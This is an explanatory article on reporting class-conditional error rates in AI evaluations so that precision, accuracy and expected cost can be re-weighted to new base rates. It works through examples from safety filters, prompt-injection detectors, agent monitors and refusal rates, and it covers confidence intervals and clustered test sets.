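# Reporting Class-Conditional Error Rates in AI Evaluations So That Performance Can Be Re-weighted to New Base Rates

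## What are class-conditional error rates, and why does accuracy depend on the base rate?

A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as harmful and benign prompts, or correct and incorrect answers. Developers evaluate it on a test set of cases whose correct classes they already know. They can calculate a single error rate over all the cases, or group the cases by their correct class and calculate an error rate for each group. These group rates are called class-conditional error rates.

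A test set rarely has the same proportion of each class as the population where people will use the system. A single error rate depends on both how well the system handles each class and how common each class is in the test set. Class-conditional rates measure errors within each class separately, so a reader can work out the system's overall error rate on a different mix of cases.

### One detector and 1,000 prompts

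Take an imaginary detector that screens the prompts people send to a chatbot and flags the harmful ones. Its developers try it on 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and get this two-by-two table:

| | Truly harmful | Truly benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 (true positives) | 25 (false positives) | 475 |
| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives) | 475 (true negatives) | 525 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

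"Positive" means the class the detector looks for, here the harmful prompts. True positives are harmful prompts that the detector flags, and false negatives are harmful prompts that it misses. False positives are benign prompts that it flags, and true negatives are benign prompts that it does not flag.

Reading down the columns gives the class-conditional rates. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the system flags, which here is 450 of 500, or 0.90. Machine learning papers usually call it recall or the true-positive rate. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the system does not flag, which here is 475 of 500, or 0.95. Subtracting each rate from one gives the error rates, a miss rate of 0.10 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. A developer can publish either pair, since readers can calculate one from the other.

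Other figures are calculated from both columns. Precision, which medicine calls the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive (450 of 475, or 0.947). Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system gets right (925 of 1,000, or 0.925). The flag rate is the share of all cases that the system flags (475 of 1,000, or 0.475), and an operator can observe it without knowing which prompts are harmful. The base rate, which statisticians also call prevalence and often write as π, is the share of positives in the population. The developers set it to 0.50 in this test set.

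Most detectors output a score, and someone picks an operating threshold, the score above which the system flags a case. OpenAI's public moderation model returns a score for each category of content and a yes-or-no flag, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful prompts through.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured this trade-off for filters against prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an AI system's instructions. The best detector it tested caught 98.4% of injections at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary benign prompts, and over 99% at a threshold that flagged 5%. Each sensitivity therefore belongs with the specificity measured at the same threshold. Quoting the sensitivity from a lenient threshold with the specificity from a strict one overstates performance,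 because no single threshold gives both.

### The same detector when harmful prompts are rare

Now suppose that the chatbot goes live and only one prompt in a hundred is harmful. Counting 10,000 prompts keeps the numbers whole:

| | Truly harmful | Truly benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector still catches 90% of harmful prompts and passes 95% of benign ones. Its accuracy is now 0.950 (9,495 out of 10,000), slightly higher than the 0.925 in the test, but its precision has fallen from 0.947 to 0.154 (90 out of 585). A moderator reviewing the alerts will see eleven false alarms for every two harmful prompts.

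Accuracy changes with the base rate because it is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the share of cases in each class. When the classes are equal in size, accuracy is midway between the two. At a 1% base rate, benign prompts get 99% of the weight, so accuracy nearly equals specificity. Accuracy rose here only because this detector does better on benign prompts than on harmful ones. If the two rates were swapped, accuracy would have fallen from 0.925 to about 0.90.

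Precision changes much more because true alerts and false alarms come from groups of very different sizes. True alerts are 90% of 100 prompts, or 90, while false alarms are 5% of 9,900 prompts, or 495.

A detector that flagged nothing would have a sensitivity of zero but an accuracy of 0.99, four percentage points above the working detector, because it would get all 9,900 benign prompts right. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, where they checked human labels for OpenAI's moderation system. They noted that agreement between annotators and auditors could be "arbitrarily high" because true negatives were so abundant. They therefore replaced random audits with audits of ten samples per category that annotators had labelled as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%.

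Real detectors follow the same arithmetic. One of Shire and Kim's filters has an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.98 on the held-out test data. Its precision is 0.893 when one prompt in ten is an injection, 0.431 when one in a hundred is, and 0.070 when one in a thousand is. Shire and Kim calculated these precision figures from the filter's error rates rather than observing them in live traffic, so the figures show the effect of changing only the base rate.

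*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of legitimate interactions alone. If 1% of 100,000 interactions are attacks, the defence stops 900 attacks and disturbs 990 legitimate ones, for a precision of 47.6%. If attacks become ten times rarer, precision stays at about that level (47.4%) only if the defence leaves 99.9% of legitimate interactions alone. Keeping precision steady after a tenfold drop in the base rate therefore requires roughly a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate. That is demanding for very rare harms, and higher sensitivity cannot substitute for it because sensitivity has little room left to rise.

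The base rate can also change which of two systems looks better. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images, including an ensemble that pools several of them. At a 1% base rate, one of the single detectors has a precision of 0.565 and the ensemble has a precision of 0.128, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times higher. An earlier comparison in the same paper had made the ensemble look like the better choice.

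Some summary measures do not depend on the base rate, which makes them easy to misread. The best known is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained a detector of AI agents that an attacker has taken over, and it reached an AUROC of 0.879. They set its threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The AUROC was correct, but it measures ranking across all thresholds, and an analyst with a queue of alerts needs to know how the detector performs at one threshold on one population.

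### Why test sets hold so many positives

Abbasi and colleagues also audited eleven evaluations of such agent detectors. In the test sets that mixed both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. The researchers expect successful attacks to be a small and unknown share of the sessions a real security team reviews.

There is a practical reason for this, which is that rare cases take a lot of labeling to find. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts, and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. Finding 100 self-harm prompts by random sampling would therefore mean labeling about 250,000 prompts. Even 100 is a modest number. If a test set has only ten harmful prompts, one extra miss lowers the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points.

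So developers enrich their test sets with rare cases. One method is to use a model to find them. *Agile Modeling* (2023), which presents a way to build image classifiers quickly, sorted candidate images into buckets by model score and had people label images from each bucket. This produced a fairly balanced set of positives and negatives, including hard examples, from a small number of labels. Another method is to write the rare cases. For its voice models, OpenAI generated spoken prompts from its safety policies, partly to cover "rare or hard-to-sample" situations. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which describes this process, warns that the figures do not indicate safety performance across all production traffic.

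A few evaluations include both a natural sample and one enriched with the rare class. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand people from long real conversations, has a proportional sample of 1,227 messages, drawn without regard to whether answering them takes memory of earlier talk. Only 40 of the usable messages needed it, so the benchmark adds 364 that all do. The paper describes this added group as one that "supplies power and no rate", meaning that it helps measure how a system handles the rare class but not how rare that class is.

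A test set whose class sizes were fixed in advance cannot directly show precision. The statistics primer *Biostatistics* gives the example of an old blood-sugar test for diabetes, which two researchers applied to 70 diabetic patients and 510 presumably healthy people. The test was positive for 56 of the patients and 49 of the healthy subjects, giving a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Because the researchers had chosen the size of each group, the precision in their sample, 56 out of 105 positive results or 0.53, depends on that choice. With 700 patients, the same sensitivity and the same healthy group, it would have been 0.92. The primer notes that when the totals are fixed like this, only the percentages within each true class are meaningful. The same applies to a safety benchmark with 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts.

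### Which AI evaluations this concerns

The two-by-two table fits any system that makes a yes-or-no decision about cases with a knowable answer. What counts as positive is a convention, and it changes from one kind of evaluation to another:

| System | Positive case | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | Harmful prompt or output | Share of harmful content it flags | Share of benign content it flags |
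| Detector of AI-made content | AI-made text, image or voice | Share of AI-made items it flags | Share of human-made items it flags |
| Monitor of AI agents | Session with an attack or misconduct | Share of bad sessions it flags | Share of normal sessions it flags |
| LLM judge | Correct answer | Share of correct answers it passes | Share of incorrect answers it passes |
| Model that should refuse some requests | Request it should refuse | Share of those requests it refuses | Share of legitimate requests it refuses |

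*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can predict, from an agent's early steps, that the agent will end up doing something unethical. It gives an example for monitors at a higher base rate. If 8% of cases are malicious, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a precision of only 44%. Most of its alerts are therefore false, even though malicious cases are far more common than one in a thousand.

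An LLM judge is a language model that grades the outputs of other models. It can be the system under test, as in the table row above, or it can supply the true classes for testing another system. When OpenAI measured the safety filters of ChatGPT Images 2.0, an automated grader used the consensus of ten judgements to decide which images broke the rules. The reported recall is the share of those images that the filters caught, so any mistakes by the grader affect the filters' apparent sensitivity.

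The last row of the table covers chatbots, which make the same kind of decision without a separate detector when they answer some requests and decline others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on both how safely the model handles harmful requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones. Both measures are needed because a model that refused everything would look perfect on the first.

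### The assumption behind the second table

The detector's rates of 0.90 and 0.95 stayed the same when the base rate changed from 50% to 1%. Keeping them fixed is valid under label shift, where the base rate changes but the distribution of cases within each true class does not. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) gives the example of a classifier moved to another hospital, where the diseases are the same but their prevalences differ.

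Writers on medical testing disagree on how far to rely on sensitivity and specificity staying fixed. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat both as inherently stable "for all intents and purposes", and leaves the exceptions as an advanced topic. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) argue in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that both rates usually vary with the prevalence of a disease and with how severe or borderline the cases are, and that the conditions for them to stay fixed "are rarely met".

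This dispute also applies to AI evaluations. Live users may write harmful prompts that are subtler than those in the test set, or benign prompts that look more suspicious, and then 0.90 and 0.95 are the wrong rates to re-weight. If a developer publishes error rates for each true class, and an outsider roughly knows the base rate in another setting, can the outsider predict how the system will perform there, and how far off might the prediction be?

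## How is a published result re-weighted, and how precise is the answer?

A reader who knows the example detector's sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.95) can work out how it would perform where 1% of prompts are harmful by redrawing the two-by-two table for 10,000 prompts. A few short formulas give the answer for any base rate. They rely on the label-shift assumption, which holds sensitivity and specificity fixed as the base rate changes, so their accuracy depends on how well that assumption holds.

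### Accuracy and precision at a new base rate

Accuracy is the average of the two rates, weighted by each class's share of the cases, π for positives and 1 − π for negatives:

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

At a 1% base rate, accuracy is 0.009 + 0.9405, or 0.9495. As the base rate π goes from 0 to 1, accuracy moves in a straight line from the specificity to the sensitivity, so this detector's accuracy always stays between 0.90 and 0.95.

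For precision, true alerts make up π × sensitivity of all cases and false alarms make up (1 − π) × (1 − specificity), so

precision = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

This is Bayes' theorem applied to an alert. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, recommend plotting it against the base rate on a logarithmic scale, because real base rates can differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

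The same formula is easier to use in terms of odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99 that a prompt is harmful. Once the detector has flagged the prompt,

odds that the alert is true = π/(1 − π) × sensitivity/(1 − specificity)

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of a positive result, which is the rate at which the system flags positive cases divided by the rate at which it flags negative ones. For this detector it is 0.90/0.05, or 18. The test set results affect precision only through this ratio.

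| Base rate | Odds before the alert | Odds after the alert | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 18 | 0.947 | 0.925 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.945 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.182 | 0.154 | 0.950 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.950 |

Half the alerts are true when the starting odds are 1 to 18, a base rate of about 5.3%. Well below that rate, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so each tenfold drop in the base rate cuts precision almost tenfold.

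A reader with the individual test results can re-weight case by case instead. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) weights each case by the new base rate of its class divided by that class's base rate in the test. In the example, the weights are 0.02 for a harmful prompt and 1.98 for a benign one. With these weights, the 450 harmful and 475 benign prompts that the detector got right add up to 949.5 out of 1,000, the same accuracy as before.

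Flores and colleagues also adjust the system's scores to the new base rate before applying a threshold. Suppose the detector's scores are accurate probabilities on the balanced test set. A prompt with a score of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1 of being harmful there, but at a 1% base rate its odds are 9 to 99, a probability of 8%. An operator who wants to flag only prompts that are more likely harmful than benign would have to raise the threshold from 0.50 to 0.99 on the old scale. The re-weighted figures describe the system at its published threshold, which may be a poor choice for the new population.

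### More than two classes, and errors that cost different amounts

Many systems sort cases into several classes, and some mistakes are worse than others. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, handles both with a quantity called the expected cost:

expected cost = Σᵢ Pᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ

Here Pᵢ is the share of cases in class i, Rᵢⱼ is the fraction of those cases for which the system makes decision j, and cᵢⱼ is the cost of that decision for a case in class i. The table of Rᵢⱼ values is the confusion matrix with each row divided by its total. Ferrer points out that an evaluator can replace the test set's Pᵢ with the expected deployment shares and keep the measured Rᵢⱼ, without resampling the data. Speech researchers use this measure routinely, but it is rare in the rest of machine learning.

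If every error costs 1 and every correct decision costs 0, the expected cost is the error rate, or one minus accuracy. Accuracy then depends only on the diagonal of the matrix, which holds each class's recall. Precision depends on more of it, as an invented content filter with three classes shows:

| True class | Decides benign | Decides self-harm | Decides violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
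| Self-harm | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Violence | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

With equal classes, the accuracy is 0.87. It rises to 0.956 if 97% of live prompts are benign, 1% concern self-harm and 2% concern violence, which can be calculated from the three recalls alone. Calculating the precision of the self-harm label requires the whole self-harm column, because false alarms come from both other classes. In the same population, that precision is 0.215. It falls to 0.188 if violent prompts rise to 10% of traffic and benign prompts fall to 89%, even though self-harm prompts are as common as before and the filter detects the same share of them.

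*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that macro precision, the unweighted average of every class's precision, changes with the class shares, although macro recall does not. The paper suggests recalculating macro precision for a stated set of shares, such as equal ones.

Unequal costs require the rest of the matrix and can change whether a system is worth using. At a 1% base rate with equal costs, the example detector has an expected cost of 0.0505, compared with 0.01 for flagging nothing. Ferrer divides the system's cost by the cost of the best fixed decision. A result above 1, here about 5, means that the operator would do better without the system. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the detector's cost is 0.0695, compared with 0.20 for flagging nothing, so it is well worth running. The break-even cost ratio is 5.5, which is also the number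 of false alarms per true alert. An operator can therefore use precision to judge whether to run the detector, by asking whether catching one harmful prompt is worth dealing with 5.5 false alarms.

The decisions need not match the classes either. A filter might block a prompt, let it through or send it to a human reviewer. The formula works the same way with a third column, provided the developer publishes how often prompts in each true class receive each decision.

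### Working back from precision and recall

Many papers give precision and recall and leave out the false-positive rate. Turning the odds formula around recovers it, if the paper also states the test set's base rate π₀:

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision)/precision × π₀/(1 − π₀)

A precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.80 on a balanced test set imply a false-positive rate of 0.80 × 0.111, or 0.089. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.089, or 9. At a 1% base rate, the odds that a flagged item is a true positive are therefore 9 to 99, which gives a precision of 0.083.

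A reader who only wants the new precision can get its odds by multiplying the old precision's odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones. Recall cancels out of this calculation, but it is needed for accuracy, expected cost or the number of missed cases.

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for checking the shortcut on real images, from a contest called RARE25 to detect early cancer in pictures of the oesophagus. The hidden test set had 3,232 images with neoplasia (abnormal growth) and 23,176 without. At the threshold that caught 90% of the neoplasia, the winning system had a precision of 0.320. With one positive image per hundred negatives, the shortcut predicts a precision of 0.033. The organisers drew 1,000 resamples with that ratio and got a median precision of 0.035. The small gap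 probably comes from resampling and from resetting the threshold each time to reach 90% recall.

Rounding can make the conversion imprecise when precision is close to 1. A precision reported as "0.99" could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, which corresponds to odds from 66 to 199. If the test set was balanced, the precision at a 1% base rate could then be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.67, before accounting for sampling error. Reporting the raw counts avoids this rounding error.

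Accuracy alone cannot be converted to a new base rate, because one number cannot determine both sensitivity and the false-positive rate. An accuracy of 0.925 on a balanced test could come from a sensitivity of 0.85 with no false positives, or from perfect sensitivity with a false-positive rate of 0.15. At a 1% base rate, the first system has a precision of 1 and the second has a precision of 0.063. F1 alone cannot be converted either, since an F1 of 0.90 on balanced data is compatible with any precision from 0.043 to 1 at a 1% base rate. Recall and the test base rate, together with either accuracy or F1, are enough to solve for both rates.

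*Fusion Under Component Failure* tested detectors on 2,000 images of faces, half of them AI-made. The best single detector and the ensemble have the same accuracy, 0.947, and the ensemble looks slightly better on F1, at 0.948 against 0.944. But the single detector's precision of 0.9923 and recall of 0.901 imply that it wrongly flags only 0.7% of real faces as AI-made, while the ensemble wrongly flags 6.6%. Because of that difference, at a 1% base rate the single detector's precision is 0.565 and the ensemble's is 0.128, and their accuracies are 0.992 and 0.934. These rates deserve some caution because the real and AI-made faces had different JPEG compression, which could have helped the detectors tell them apart.

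### When the better system depends on the base rate

Consider two invented systems. System A has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, and system B has 0.70 and 0.99.

| Measure | A at 50% | B at 50% | A at 1% | B at 1% | Base rate at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.925 | 0.845 | 0.901 | 0.987 | 26.5% |
| F1 | 0.927 | 0.819 | 0.160 | 0.520 | 19.5% |
| Precision | 0.905 | 0.986 | 0.088 | 0.414 | None |

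System A's accuracy is 0.25 higher than System B's on positive cases and 0.09 lower on negative cases. Their overall accuracies are equal when 0.25π = 0.09(1 − π), which gives a base rate of π = 0.265. System A is more accurate at higher base rates and less accurate at lower ones.

The system with the higher likelihood ratio has the higher precision at every base rate, because a change in base rate multiplies both systems' odds that a flagged case is positive by the same factor. B's ratio is 70 and A's is 9.5, so B always has the higher precision. B is not necessarily the better system, though, because it misses 30% of positive cases and precision doesn't measure misses. At a 1% base rate, A has the lower expected harm if a miss is more than about 36 times as harmful as a false alarm.

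*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* makes this comparison geometrically by plotting each system as a point, with its false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and its sensitivity on the vertical axis. For any given base rate and pair of error costs, systems with the same expected cost lie on a straight line whose slope depends on those values. The best available system always lies on the upper-left boundary of the points' convex hull. A buyer can therefore rule out every system below that boundary before knowing the base rate, and needs the base rate only to choose among the rest.

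Rankings based on measures that combine many thresholds can also reverse when the base rate changes. Brabec and colleagues show this for the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A developer could pick a test base rate at which its own system ranks first. Brabec and colleagues advise plotting such scores over a range of base rates instead of printing one value.

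The contest results follow this pattern. On the full test set, a team from the German Cancer Research Center had the largest area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.822. At one positive per hundred negatives, a team from the University of Tokyo had the highest median area, at 0.532, but Jaspers and colleagues found it in first place in only 58% of the resamples. The German team led on precision at 90% recall at both base rates, as the formula predicts when recall is fixed.

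### An early test on 30 medical tasks

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested re-weighting in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained a neural network for each of 30 public medical image tasks, which had two to eight classes each, and measured its performance on a test set with equally common classes. For the "deployment" data, they set aside another 30% of the images and drew subsets where the most common class was one to ten times as common as the rarest.

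Test accuracy differed from accuracy on these subsets by up to 0.18 for the models as trained, and by up to 0.41 for models whose scores the researchers had re-calibrated to the new class shares. Re-calibration probably widened the gap because it pushes borderline cases towards the common class, which raises accuracy on the skewed data and lowers it on the balanced test. A two-class model that assigned every image to the larger class would show a gap of this size if it scored 0.50 on the balanced test and 0.91 on the skewed data. F1 was off by up to 0.46.

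Expected cost computed with the new class shares stayed close to its true value throughout, even when the researchers added random errors to the shares. They set the cost of every misclassification to 1, so expected cost equals one minus accuracy. The experiment therefore compares the same quantity with and without re-weighting, and the whole improvement comes from using the right class shares.

The result supports the arithmetic but provides little evidence about new populations. Each subset came from the same pool of images as the test set, so the tumours in the "deployment" data looked like the tumours in the test, and label shift held by construction. The resamples in the RARE25 contest have the same limitation. Godau and colleagues end their recommended procedure with further validation on data from the new site. A ratio of ten to one is also mild compared with the base rates of one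 in a thousand or less at which safety filters may operate.

### How wide is the interval around a re-weighted figure?

The published sensitivity is estimated from only the positive cases in the test set, and the false-positive rate from only the negative ones. The precision of each estimate therefore depends on the number of cases in that class, not on the total number of cases.

For a single rate, the textbook 95% confidence interval is the Wald interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1, where good classifiers' rates lie. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated many evaluations and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true rate. With high rates and fewer than 50 cases, the Wald interval often contained it less than 90% of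 the time, and sometimes 60% or less. The Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards one half, came close to 95%. For a recall of 0.88 measured on 30 positive cases, the Wald interval is 0.763 to 0.996 and the Wilson interval is 0.719 to 0.955. Measuring a recall of 0.90 to within five percentage points takes about 145 positive cases by a similar method, and halving that margin takes about 560.

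Re-weighted precision depends on both rates at once. Ying, Maguire and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data*, give a method that works on the logarithm of the odds. With n₁ positive and n₀ negative test cases, the variance of the log odds is

(1 − sensitivity)/(sensitivity × n₁) + specificity/((1 − specificity) × n₀)

In counts, this variance is 1/TP − 1/n₁ + 1/FP − 1/n₀, where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. For the example detector it is 0.0002 + 0.0380, so the standard error is 0.196. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.383, and raising e to that power gives a factor of 1.47. At a 1% base rate, the odds that a flagged item is a true positive are 0.182, and dividing and multiplying them by 1.47 gives 0.124 and 0.267. Converted back to probabilities, the precision is 0.154, with a 95% interval from 0.110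 to 0.211.

Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the 25 false positives, since the 450 true positives contribute less than 1% of the variance. With k false positives in a large test set, the odds are uncertain by a factor of roughly e^(1.96/√k), which is about 1.5 for 25 false positives and 1.2 for 100. Even a test with 10,000 benign prompts estimates precision poorly if it produces only five false positives.

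When the reader picks a hypothetical base rate, the variance does not depend on it, so the factor of 1.47 applies in every population. If the base rate is instead estimated from a sample, the error in that estimate widens the interval. *Analysis of Predictive Values Based on Individual Risk Factors in Multi-Modality Trials* simulates intervals for that situation.

Brabec and colleagues offer a cruder method that is easy to check by hand. It calculates precision twice, using the least favourable pair of values from the two rates' intervals and then the most favourable pair. For the example detector, the Wilson intervals are 0.871 to 0.923 for sensitivity and 0.034 to 0.073 for the false-positive rate. At a 1% base rate, precision then lies between 0.108 and 0.215, almost the same range as before. If each interval has 95% confidence, the two together have at least 90% confidence.

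Applying the test set's ordinary standard error to the re-weighted precision gives a range that is far too narrow. With 475 alerts and a precision of 0.947 in the test set, that standard error is 0.010, which would give a range of 0.134 to 0.174. *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities* compares six methods for studies that over-sample patients with a disease. It includes this method and notes that the method's proportions do not correspond to the corrected precision.

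A modest test set can show which detector is more precise without showing exactly how precise each one is. At a 1% base rate, the log-odds method gives the single image detector's precision an interval from 0.38 to 0.73, which is wide because the detector flagged only seven of the 1,000 real faces. The ensemble flagged 66, and its interval is 0.10 to 0.16. The single detector is clearly more precise at that base rate on images like these, but it is still unclear whether most of its alerts would be true.

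*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommended building a test set with the deployment base rate where possible, and treated adjusted precision as a fallback. Just over a year later, Brabec and colleagues argued against discarding cases to match the base rate. They used an image classifier to find agamas, a kind of lizard, which made up one in a thousand of the test images, and they wanted its precision at one in a hundred. They could re-weight the full set, or discard other images until agamas made up 1% of the remaining 5,000. When they repeated the discarding 30 times, the precision-recall curves varied considerably from one draw to the next. Discarding positive cases to lower the base rate is just as harmful. The example test set has 500 benign prompts, so a 1% base rate would mean keeping only five of its 500 harmful prompts.

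### When the test finds no false alarms

The log-odds method fails if the system made no false positives, because it divides by their number. Zero false positives is the result a developer would most like to publish, and at face value it implies a precision of 100% at every base rate.

When n benign cases produce no false alarms, statisticians use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate at about 3/n. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n cases is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. Medical writers have discussed the rule since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and they use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. This limit is one-sided; the upper end of a two-sided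 95% interval is nearer 3.7/n.

Zero false alarms in 300 benign prompts are still consistent with a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose that sensitivity is 0.90 and one prompt in a thousand is harmful. Precision is then 100% if the false-positive rate is zero, but only 0.0009/(0.0009 + 0.00999), or 8%, if the rate is 1%, which means about eleven false alarms for every true alert. A sample of 300 benign prompts is too small to distinguish these two rates.

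To guarantee a precision of at least 50% at that base rate, the false-positive rate has to be at most 0.0009, which takes about 3,300 clean benign cases. The requirement grows quickly for rarer harms and stricter targets:

| Base rate | Clean benign cases for precision of at least 50% | For at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 330 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,300 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33,000 | 300,000 |

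These figures treat the sensitivity of 0.90 as known and assume that the detector raises no false alarms in the test. A single false alarm raises the number of benign cases needed from 3,300 to about 5,300. Collecting them is less work than it sounds, because live traffic is nearly all benign when harm is rare, and someone has to check only the flagged prompts to count the false alarms.

The same limit applies to tests that look for harmful behaviour and find none. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any fixed way of scoring harm and any cap on the number of trials, there is a harm rate too low for a clean result to be informative. More varied prompts do not remove this limit, but stricter scoring can, because counting borderline outputs as well raises the rate of the event being counted. The result then applies to that broader event.

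### Test cases that come in clusters

All these intervals assume the test cases are independent. AI test sets often break this assumption, for example when developers write 25 prompts from one template, take several messages from one conversation or ask ten questions about one passage. If a detector wrongly flags one prompt from a template, it is more likely to flag the others, so 25 such prompts carry less information than 25 unrelated ones.

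Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ for clusters of m cases, where ρ is the correlation between the results of two cases in the same cluster. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Even a weak correlation matters when the clusters are large. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for clusters of 10 and 3.4 for clusters of 25.

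Suppose the example test set has that correlation and is built from 40 templates, 20 for each class, with 25 prompts from each template. The 500 benign prompts then give about as much information as 147 independent ones. The estimate of precision at a 1% base rate is still 0.154, but its interval widens from 0.110–0.211 to about 0.08–0.27.

Ying and colleagues show a milder case, with data from both eyes of 100 premature infants. Treating the 200 eyes as independent gave a 95% interval for sensitivity 22.4 percentage points wide. Two methods that allow for the correlation between an infant's eyes gave widths of 23.2 and 23.9 points. The difference is small because each cluster is only two eyes. One of those methods, the cluster bootstrap, also works for re-weighted precision. The analyst draws whole infants at random with replacement, recalculates sensitivity and specificity, applies the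 precision formula at the chosen base rate, and repeats this about a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. For an AI test set, the analyst would draw whole templates or conversations instead of infants.

With few clusters, even the corrected intervals can be too narrow. Anglin simulated 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, and intervals from a version of the cluster bootstrap contained the true value only 91.7% of the time. Also redrawing texts within each person raised this to 94.7%. An analytic interval that used the effective sample size and allowed for the small number of people also reached 94.7%.

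For language-model benchmarks, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations between questions in the same group to the ordinary formula. If the answers within a group always agree, the group counts as one observation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested this correction on simulated data and found that the resulting confidence intervals, which rely on a normal approximation, still fail when the evaluation is small.

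The correlation between repeated judgements has to be calculated separately within each true class. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) studied language models that judged the same answers several times. An accurate model accepts nearly all the correct answers and rejects nearly all the incorrect ones, so its repeated judgements look highly correlated when the two groups are pooled. Two of the models seemed to have much higher correlation than the rest, but the difference disappeared when correct and incorrect answers were analysed separately.

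Clustering weakens a result most when the test produced no false alarms. With a design effect of 3.4, 300 clean prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper limit on the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 3.4%. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the lowest plausible precision falls from 8% to under 3%, and raising it to 50% takes about 11,300 clean prompts instead of 3,300. A test without any errors gives no information about how errors cluster, so the analyst has to take the correlation from another test or assume a value.

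## What do AI evaluations publish today?

Many current reports give the class-conditional error rates needed to re-weight performance to new base rates, but few include the calculation. Figures from live traffic are usually not enough for re-weighting.

### System cards

The practice of publishing such rates alongside a machine learning model goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2019), which proposed a short standard document for every released model. For classifiers, it recommended reporting false-positive and false-negative rates, broken down by groups of people. Developers of large language models now publish much longer documents, usually called system cards.

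Anthropic's system cards report results for harmful and benign requests separately. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that violate its usage policy, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4, and put refusals of benign requests in a separate table. Later that year, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 gave harmless responses to 99.78% of violating requests and refused 0.23% of benign ones.

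These two rates allow a rough calculation. If every harmless response to a violating request were a refusal, the likelihood ratio would be 0.9978/0.0023, or about 434. The share of the model's refusals that were justified would then be 81% if 1% of requests violated the policy, and 30% if 0.1% did. The benign refusal rate affects this share most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 0.05% of benign requests. At that rate and the same sensitivity, the 30% would rise to 67%.

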